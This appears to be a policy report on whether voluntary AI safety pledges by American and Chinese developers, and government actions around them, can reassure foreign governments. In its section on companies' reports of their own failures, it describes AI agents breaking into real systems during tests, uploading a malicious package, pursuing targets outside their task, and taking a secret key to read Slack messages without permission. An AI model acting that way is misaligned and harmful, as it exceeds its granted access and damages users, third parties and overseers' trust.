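|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

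The index also shows roughly how well companies have kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated one, though reviewers found some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. More than a year after the deadline, the institute was still asking two other signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to publish a full framework.

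Small differences between the scores mean little, since they average seven people's judgments and each reviewer could weigh the evidence differently.

The information-sharing grade also measures more than disclosure. One of its ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organized. A company with excellent system cards could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with that statement.

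The most useful finding for a foreign defense ministry may be that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute also relays an exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran. He said he did not know how the system had been used. A developer cannot use a system card to inform foreign governments of military uses it does not know about.

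### Weakened and conditional pledges to pause

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

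Anthropic's change is the best documented. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into levels for increasingly capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July update of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

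Anthropic (2026) mainly argues that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also says its thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive. One company may also be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

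These are serious arguments, and the first applies to foreign competitors as much as domestic ones. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen." It gave up the promise before it had become difficult to keep. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment.

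A public pledge binds a company only if breaking it brings a penalty. Anthropic was criticized, but its overall grade in the AI Safety Index stayed at C+, and it still ranked first. A foreign government that had counted on the 2023 pledge would have lost its assurance. Whether the new policy fits the Seoul commitments is also debatable. They allow a company to revise its approach if it explains why, and Anthropic explained at length. But they also include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do.

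Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate its research or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

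Both promises depend on what Anthropic can learn about its competitors, and the company expects to often have too little information. Foreign disclosures therefore have a practical use largely separate from diplomacy, because a Chinese developer that could prove it had strong safeguards might trigger a promise by an American one. If a developer publishes nothing, the second promise is nearly impossible to trigger.

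Companies have also made broader offers to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All the offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

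A conditional offer to pause can still be informative if a rival might accept it, because a company that has no intention of stopping takes a risk by making it. But the companies left open what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge compliance. Nobody can accept an offer without those terms, so making it carries almost no risk, and a foreign government should treat it as very weak evidence that the companies would stop.

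### Reports of their own failures

Companies sometimes publish facts that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that during a hacking test called ExploitGym, its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It also built a new test with a tempting target outside the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after that target in more than half the runs, while Astra never did.

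Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly dismissed signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

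Such reports carry more information than a pledge does, but how much more depends on who else knew about the incidents. Hugging Face could have announced the break-in itself, and the people who run a public repository can find a malicious package, so keeping quiet would have been risky for both companies. The reports also show how good the models are at hacking, which may appeal to some customers and investors.

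Disclosing failures that only the company could have discovered is better evidence of candor. For example, OpenAI reported that when it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra in a simulated setting, its monitoring system flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior. In one case, an employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, with no sign that it had permission.

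A foreign government that reads a company's reports of model failures should trust the company's account more but have less confidence in the company's control over its models. However, the reports come from companies' own testing, so they are weak evidence that anyone would disclose a similar failure in a classified military system.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 both companies made it easier for outsiders to check such accounts. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes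 its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A foreign reader of the Astra card can't tell alone whether the unpublished evidence supports the published conclusion. These arrangements address that problem, but much depends on what the company redacts. Removing a customer's name may leave a finding intact, but the reader may never learn of a finding that the company removes entirely.

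Anthropic has fuller rules for a separate process, the outside review of its periodic Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. Reviewers see nearly everything that the public version omits. They publish their own view of the company's reasoning, including whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to a disagreement. A foreign government could learn from this that a hidden passage is important without learning its contents. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report covers models capable of automating the company's research and omits so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the choice of reviewers, requests one. A review requested by the Trust may be private. In February 2026 the company said that its models did not yet require a review, though it was running trials.

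The assessors' nationality may also limit how far they can reassure a rival state. All four organizations working with OpenAI are based in the United States or Britain, and officials in Beijing could suspect them of sharing the companies' loyalties. Anthropic's rules for its Risk Report reviewers would do little to ease that suspicion, because they forbid them to disclose confidential national security matters.

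## Safety commitments by Chinese AI developers

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit in May 2024. It was then a start-up with the third-largest share of China's market for language models sold to businesses. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers approached other Chinese companies beforehand, because promises about frontier AI would be worth much less without developers from one of the two leading countries.

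### From Seoul to a Chinese text

Chinese politics is a likelier explanation for the other companies' absence than lack of interest, which Singer does not assume. A governance idea has more lasting legitimacy in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots, and the British and South Korean governments had launched this one. The Seoul text also centered on red lines when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. Singer uses both points to explain the later Chinese text, so applying them to the companies' decisions in May 2024 is an inference.

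By early 2025 there were three Chinese signatories, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specializes in AI safety. Two of them, the start-ups 01.AI and MiniMax, joined after the summit.

Signatories to the Seoul text committed to publishing a safety framework by February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept its commitments, and in July 2026 the AI Safety Index still recommended that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publish a full framework. By signing, the company showed it was willing to make the same public promise as OpenAI and Anthropic. But without a framework, a foreign government can't find out what level of danger would make Z.ai hold back a model.

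Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), on December 24, 2024. The alliance is an industry group with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of the industry ministry. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, the AI arm of state-owned China Telecom, and all three Chinese companies from the Seoul list. One English translation calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest," a literal version of its Chinese name. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories.

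### The six commitments beside the Seoul text

| Chinese commitment | Nearest part of the Seoul text | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name a leader for AI safety, set up a team, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout a model's life | Assign roles and resources, and assess risk throughout a model's life | Close on organization. A "baseline" is much vaguer than a threshold for intolerable risk. Only the Chinese text mentions open-source releases |
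| 2. Have experts attack and test models before release or update | Test for severe and novel threats | Close on method. The Chinese text gives priority to reliability in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law |
| 3. Protect training data and users' data | None specific to data | The Chinese text goes further |
| 4. Secure the software and hardware that run AI systems, and prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Partial. The Chinese text does not mention theft of weights |
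| 5. Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, uses and limits | Report abilities and limits, and publish a safety framework | Close on models. The Chinese text requires no framework and sets no deadline |
| 6. Research frontier risks, share the findings and use AI for good | Research risks to society and use AI on major world problems | Close |
| None | Set thresholds for severe risk and, "in the extreme," do not develop or deploy the model | Missing from the Chinese text |
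| None | Encourage outsiders to report flaws, and help users recognize AI-made content | Missing from the Chinese text |

Singer emphasizes where the Chinese commitments match the Seoul text. Some of the wording is identical, which suggests that the Chinese drafters worked from the Seoul text. Concordia AI calls the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken, but notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds.

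The missing threshold clause matters more to a rival government than the similarities. A Chinese signatory can set up a safety team, test its models, describe their limits and still release a model it knows to be extremely dangerous without breaking any of the six promises. The commitments mention loss of control only as a subject for research, in a reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. The clause on open-source releases could be valuable to other countries because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run or modify a model. However, the clause commits companies only to "appropriate safety measures" and lets each company decide what is appropriate.

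The Chinese text has no enforcement mechanism either, but according to Concordia AI, CAICT asked signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, pointing to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. CAICT planned to compile the answers into best practices for the industry.

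This is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges receive. But the companies were reporting to a think tank under a Chinese ministry, and a compilation of best practices does not have to reveal which company follows which practice. To learn whether DeepSeek, for example, has a working safety team, a foreign reader would need an answer from DeepSeek itself.

### The July 2025 version and DeepSeek

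The commitments reappeared in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. AI Frontiers describes the new version as a restatement with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. It adds that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round.

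DeepSeek probably remains a signatory of the original December commitments, but it did not join the expanded version in July and has not made its reasons clear. AI Frontiers reports no refusal or withdrawal by DeepSeek, though it treats the July event as a second round with its own participants, so there was apparently something new to sign. A foreign government should not infer much from DeepSeek's absence, since its December signature covered nearly everything in the July text and the original promises were already vague.

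In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies made separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The industry alliance also led that effort.

### Tests and risk monitoring

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published a detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. The framework sorts test results into green, yellow and red zones, and a red result calls for suspending development or deployment. No model in the first analysis reached the red zone. According to AI Frontiers, the lab ran its tests with software from the UK AI Security Institute and covered risks that Chinese evaluators had rarely studied, such as strategic deception. British and American officials can therefore follow the method easily. However, the framework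 does not oblige Z.ai or DeepSeek to stop if their models reach the red zone.

CAICT also tests models through its AI Safety Benchmark, which in its first version, from 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. Version 2.0, released on February 10, 2026, adds tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, and tests of AI agents and of AI in particular sectors such as energy and finance.

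The published results are much narrower than the benchmark. In 2025 they covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices. Many of these agents had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT has usually not named the models, so a foreign ministry can learn that Chinese agents have a weakness but not which developers' agents have it. Concordia AI found that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and it could not determine when CAICT would test the rest.

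Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models independently of their developers. Its quarterly report of May 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 in July, and the August update listed in its *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A change of method between versions could explain part of the increase, but the unfavorable findings are fairly credible because a monitor based in Beijing has little to gain from exaggerating the danger of Chinese models.

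These sources are less independent of each other than they appear, because Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework, runs the monitoring platform and supplies much of the English-language commentary on both. Many Chinese models have public weights, so a foreign government can test them itself without relying on these sources. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release (CAISI 2026).

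### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights.

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, slightly ahead of the 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's score was still more than double the 24.4% of GLM-5.2, which had the same base and differed only in its later training.

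In *GLM-5.3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, Z.ai writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected." Z.ai had intended part of this gain. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately let the model practice finding vulnerabilities, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) explains that the model's skill at exploiting them exceeded the company's aims.

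During the delay, Z.ai planned to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It described systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make the model refuse malicious tasks. Selected launch partners, including security organizations, got access first. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users in a "trusted access" program. It also offered to audit open-source projects for flaws.

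Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology report, includes Z.ai's statement that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before the release. Cornelißen's German trade article *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the announced date passed without a release, but August 28 is exactly two weeks after the announcement. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai had published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, by August 27.

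Z.ai's delay looks like the installment cost that Anthropic incurred by holding back Claude, though the cost was probably far smaller. While the weights were unavailable, Z.ai sold access to the model through its API and through subscriptions of $18 to $168 a month. Other hosting companies could not yet offer the model, so the delay may have brought Z.ai some business. Z.ai did risk frustrating developers who want to run models themselves and losing two weeks in a close race, in which GLM-5.3 was tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the top open-weight model.

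The fixed length weakens the signal further, because Z.ai announced a two-week wait before it had finished the assessments. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether the company was prepared to withhold the weights after a bad result or had already decided to publish. Z.ai did not say which result would have stopped the release. The model card gives detailed capability scores but none from the added safety evaluation, and Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved.

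Many of the safeguards Z.ai strengthened also stop working once people have the weights. Request screening and monitoring protect a service that Z.ai runs, but someone using a downloaded copy can leave them out. Refusal training carries over to the copy, but users can reverse it. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China says removing such safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

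The license adds one restriction, a security review that any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass before selling access to GLM-5.3. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method. The requirement affects the largest cloud providers, which are also Z.ai's strongest commercial rivals. A criminal group or military unit that runs the model on its own machines needs no review.

There is a reasonable case for publishing the weights anyway. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers need tools as good as those available to Anthropic's partners. Hugging Face is a good example, because it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models declined to help. Cornelißen adds that even the most compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, and an attacker with such hardware could have paid for access to a commercial model.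 That is true, but a commercial provider can detect an attacker and close the account.

The delay was also good advertising, because it came with the news that a Chinese model had nearly matched one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. A foreign reader should therefore expect such a delay to appeal to careless companies too. If, to use invented figures, a careful developer would announce a delay with probability 0.6 and a careless developer seeking publicity would do so with probability 0.4, a reader who was initially 30% confident that Z.ai was careful would become 39% confident. This modest increase should mostly reflect greater confidence that Z.ai recognizes the danger, rather than that it would give up a release because of it.

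Z.ai may have slightly limited its future choices. It has said once that strong hacking ability justifies a delay, so it would have to explain publishing a stronger model without one.

### Moonshot's cuts to hacking ability

Moonshot took a different approach in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice environments while keeping its general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It planned to release the weights by November 4.

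*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| A version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot gave up first place among these models and, by its own count, fell behind a Chinese competitor. Downloaded copies of the model have the same weakness, and users can't restore the missing skills by switching off a filter. Retraining the model on hacking material would take more work than removing its refusals. Moonshot's act is therefore a stronger signal than Z.ai's. Moonshot can't quietly reverse the cuts after two weeks, and foreign testers can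 download the weights and measure the model's remaining ability.

Those testers can't measure how much capability Moonshot gave up, because it did not offer them the version from before the cuts. They would also find that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3. A foreign government worried about attacks on its networks therefore has more to fear from the new model, even if Moonshot was sincere about the cuts.

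### Compliance or convergence

On one reading, all of this is aimed at Beijing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. The history of the industry alliance supports this. Singer recounts that in 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups, led by CAICT officials, drew up recommendations and an industry pledge that later formed a basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an alliance text may be preparing for rules it expects soon, on top of the filings Chinese law already requires.

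The timing of both releases fits this reading. The commerce ministry consulted Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance in July about restricting foreign downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Z.ai announced its delay the following month. Moonshot's cuts came about a week after China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. But Moonshot must have begun filtering its training data before the proposal appeared, so the proposal can't fully explain the cuts. The company could have known the proposal was coming, shared the government's worry, or wanted to calm critics in Washington.

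The other reading is that Chinese companies are converging with foreign practice. The signatories described their commitments as "key to earning the trust of the global community," which suggests they were not writing only for a ministry. CAICT used American frameworks as models, and Shanghai AI Lab used British testing software. Baptista and Chen point out that Z.ai's description of its staged access echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos with selected organizations. Wagner saw Z.ai's plans as a Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics," which differs from the original in treating openness as an asset. Singer sees a pattern in which China prepares for international cooperation by first launching a domestic version. In 2023, for example, Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI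 safety.

Chinese leaders have also begun to talk about some of the same dangers. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference contained his first known mention of "loss of control" risks specific to AI, though it remains unclear whether he means the same thing by the phrase as AI safety researchers abroad do.

Both readings can be true of the same company, and compliance is not necessarily bad for a foreign government. If Beijing wants its developers to limit dangerous hacking ability, they may do so more consistently than they would out of goodwill. But the two readings imply different behavior when Beijing's wishes and foreign concerns diverge. A company that was only complying would withhold a dangerous model from foreigners and still supply it to the Chinese military, while one that had adopted the Seoul approach would apply a threshold to every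 customer. In May 2024, Z.ai agreed to publish such a threshold. Publishing it would be better evidence of convergence than another two-week delay.

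## Whether a company's pledge can speak for its home state

Suppose Z.ai published the threshold it promised in Seoul and applied it to every customer. A foreign government would still want to know whether the Chinese government could order the company to break the promise, whether the promise limited the Chinese military's use of AI, and whether the Chinese government had also committed to it. The same questions apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government. A company may give reassurance on one of these points but not the others. For example, it might refuse its government's demand, and a competitor might then accept it.

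### When private conduct or a public statement binds a state

Under international law, a state is not normally responsible for what private people and companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the people involved were acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

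This is a demanding test. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not treat their abuses of civilians as American acts because it lacked proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Under the Commission's commentary, a state is likewise not responsible for what a company does merely because it owns the company. A system card that a developer writes on its own initiative is therefore a private document, even if the home state owns shares in the developer.

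Article 11 deals with a state that "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own." The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The Court did not treat the militants' initial attack as an act of Iran, but it held that the occupation became one after Ayatollah Khomeini publicly approved it and the authorities kept it going. According to the commentary, support or endorsement is not enough, so a minister who praises a company's safety framework has not adopted it on the state's behalf.

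Articles 8 and 11 cover responsibility for conduct, which is a separate question from whether a statement binds a state. The leading case on the second question is *Nuclear Tests*, which the Court decided on December 20, 1974. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. By nine votes to six, the Court found that it had nothing left to decide, because those statements already bound France. People with authority to commit France had made them in public and intended France to be bound, and no other state had to accept the promise or give anything in return.

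The Court added that judges should read such promises narrowly. This mattered in 1995, when France announced new underground tests and New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The Court refused because its judgment had concerned atmospheric tests.

Even a president's public statement may not bind the state. In 1975 the president of Mali told a news agency that his country would accept a commission's ruling on a disputed border even if the line ran through Bamako, the capital. A chamber of the International Court of Justice later found that he had not intended to bind Mali.

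The head of an AI company cannot meet this test on behalf of a country. Officials have to make the promise themselves, or adopt the company's promise in terms that show they mean to be bound. A foreign ministry can find a nonbinding habit persuasive and a binding promise unconvincing, but it would still want to know who spoke, with what authority and about whose conduct, which are the facts used in the legal tests.

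### The order that suspended Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can overrule a developer on who may use a model. On June 12, a few days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to the company. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied to foreigners anywhere in the world. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that it made no exception for citizens of allied countries or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

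The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent these "is-informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. But it had never used one so broadly, and the two models had faced no export restrictions before.

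Anthropic said the government was worried about reported jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model past its safeguards. The company considered these weaknesses minor and common to other models. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist for. Both sides could be right, since the government may have had the power to issue the order but a weak reason for using it.

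The restriction lasted 18 days. The department also authorized release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. Then, in a letter dated June 30, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said in a post, preserved by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day.

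A company can therefore keep its promises about foreign access only if its government permits that access. Many of the measures that could make a system card believable abroad involve such access, including tests by foreign institutes and review by foreign experts. As written, the June order would have barred British government testers from both models until someone obtained a license.

This kind of order can only restrict a release, so it is less likely to make a company break a promise to hold a model back. Some governments might have found the episode reassuring, as evidence that Washington will stop a model it thinks dangerous. But because the order restricted only foreigners, a rival could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to keep the capability for Americans.

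The secrecy is also a problem for foreign readers. They learned of the order because Anthropic announced it, and a company that receives a narrower letter may comply without telling anyone. Official policy would not have prepared them for the order either. As Just Security points out, the administration had loudly opposed restricting exports of American models, and had praised the removal of bureaucratic constraints on AI developers in an executive order earlier that month.

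The suspension is one of the few acts by an AI company that a foreign government could plausibly attribute to the United States under article 8, because Anthropic was carrying out an instruction.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic. The company was supplying Claude to the military, including on classified networks, but its policy barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed any lawful use. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to agree. If it refused, he might label it a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defense.

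Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the agreement permitted use for all lawful purposes.

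Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. Just Security notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic in the June export order because of the dispute.

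Anthropic gave up government business and risked losing customers among military contractors, which was much costlier than publishing a policy. Because it did this in public, foreign officials could reasonably become more confident that Anthropic will keep a promise when its government objects. They should be less confident that it could keep one if the government were determined to stop it, because Washington threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did.

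The limits Anthropic defended would have reassured a foreign government much less. The surveillance restriction protected Americans, and Amodei's statement expressly supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so a ministry in Beijing or even Paris could expect no protection from the restriction. He objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because current models were not reliable enough, which better models could change. He also allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense.

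The refusal also did little to limit what the United States could do, since the Pentagon had another supplier a day later. Company policies would restrain the state only if several companies kept the same limits, and the government's punishment of Anthropic gave the others good reason not to.

### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Foreign governments that discount Chinese companies' pledges usually cite article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law first. It obliges organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Chinese officials reject the inference that every company is a potential spy. They point to article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect rights and follow the law. In 2019, Premier Li Keqiang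 said that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would.

The Communist Party and the state also have influence inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate party organizations. State bodies sometimes buy small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares. In 2021, a state-backed entity took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. Zhipu raised money from several city governments' investment funds before it listed in Hong Kong. None of this would make the companies' conduct attributable to China under article 8 of the Commission's articles, because a court would look for an instruction or for control over the particular act. Intelligence analysts do not have to meet that standard, and most would take the influence into account.

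American law contains compulsory powers too. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can direct communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, and the companies usually must keep this secret. The more useful comparison is how openly a company can resist. Anthropic publicly refused a demand, sued and won at least a temporary order. No leading Chinese AI developer has had a comparable public dispute with the military. Chinese companies may resist in private, but a foreign reader would have no evidence of it.

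Export rules give Beijing another means of control. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports, so ByteDance needed a license to sell TikTok's algorithm. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would give it similar power over AI tools for generating malware and finding software vulnerabilities.

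The new rules could benefit other countries by keeping powerful Chinese hacking tools away from foreign criminals. But an export ban does not stop Chinese intelligence agencies from using the same tools at home. The American order of June likewise restricted foreigners' access to hacking ability but not the government's own use of it. The Chinese controls also make open-weight releases less certain, because a developer that has promised to publish its weights may need permission. Without those releases, foreign governments would lose their best way of testing Chinese models for themselves.

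Chinese companies have denied working for the military. When the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly aiding China's military modernization, the company said the decision had no factual basis. Alibaba called similar allegations nonsense that November, after the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo. These denials may be true, but a company that did work for the military would probably deny it too.

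When a model's weights are open, a company can truthfully deny military ties without settling whether the military uses its model. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's model. Norinco could have downloaded the model like anyone else, so DeepSeek could have no relationship with the Chinese military and still be the source of its software.

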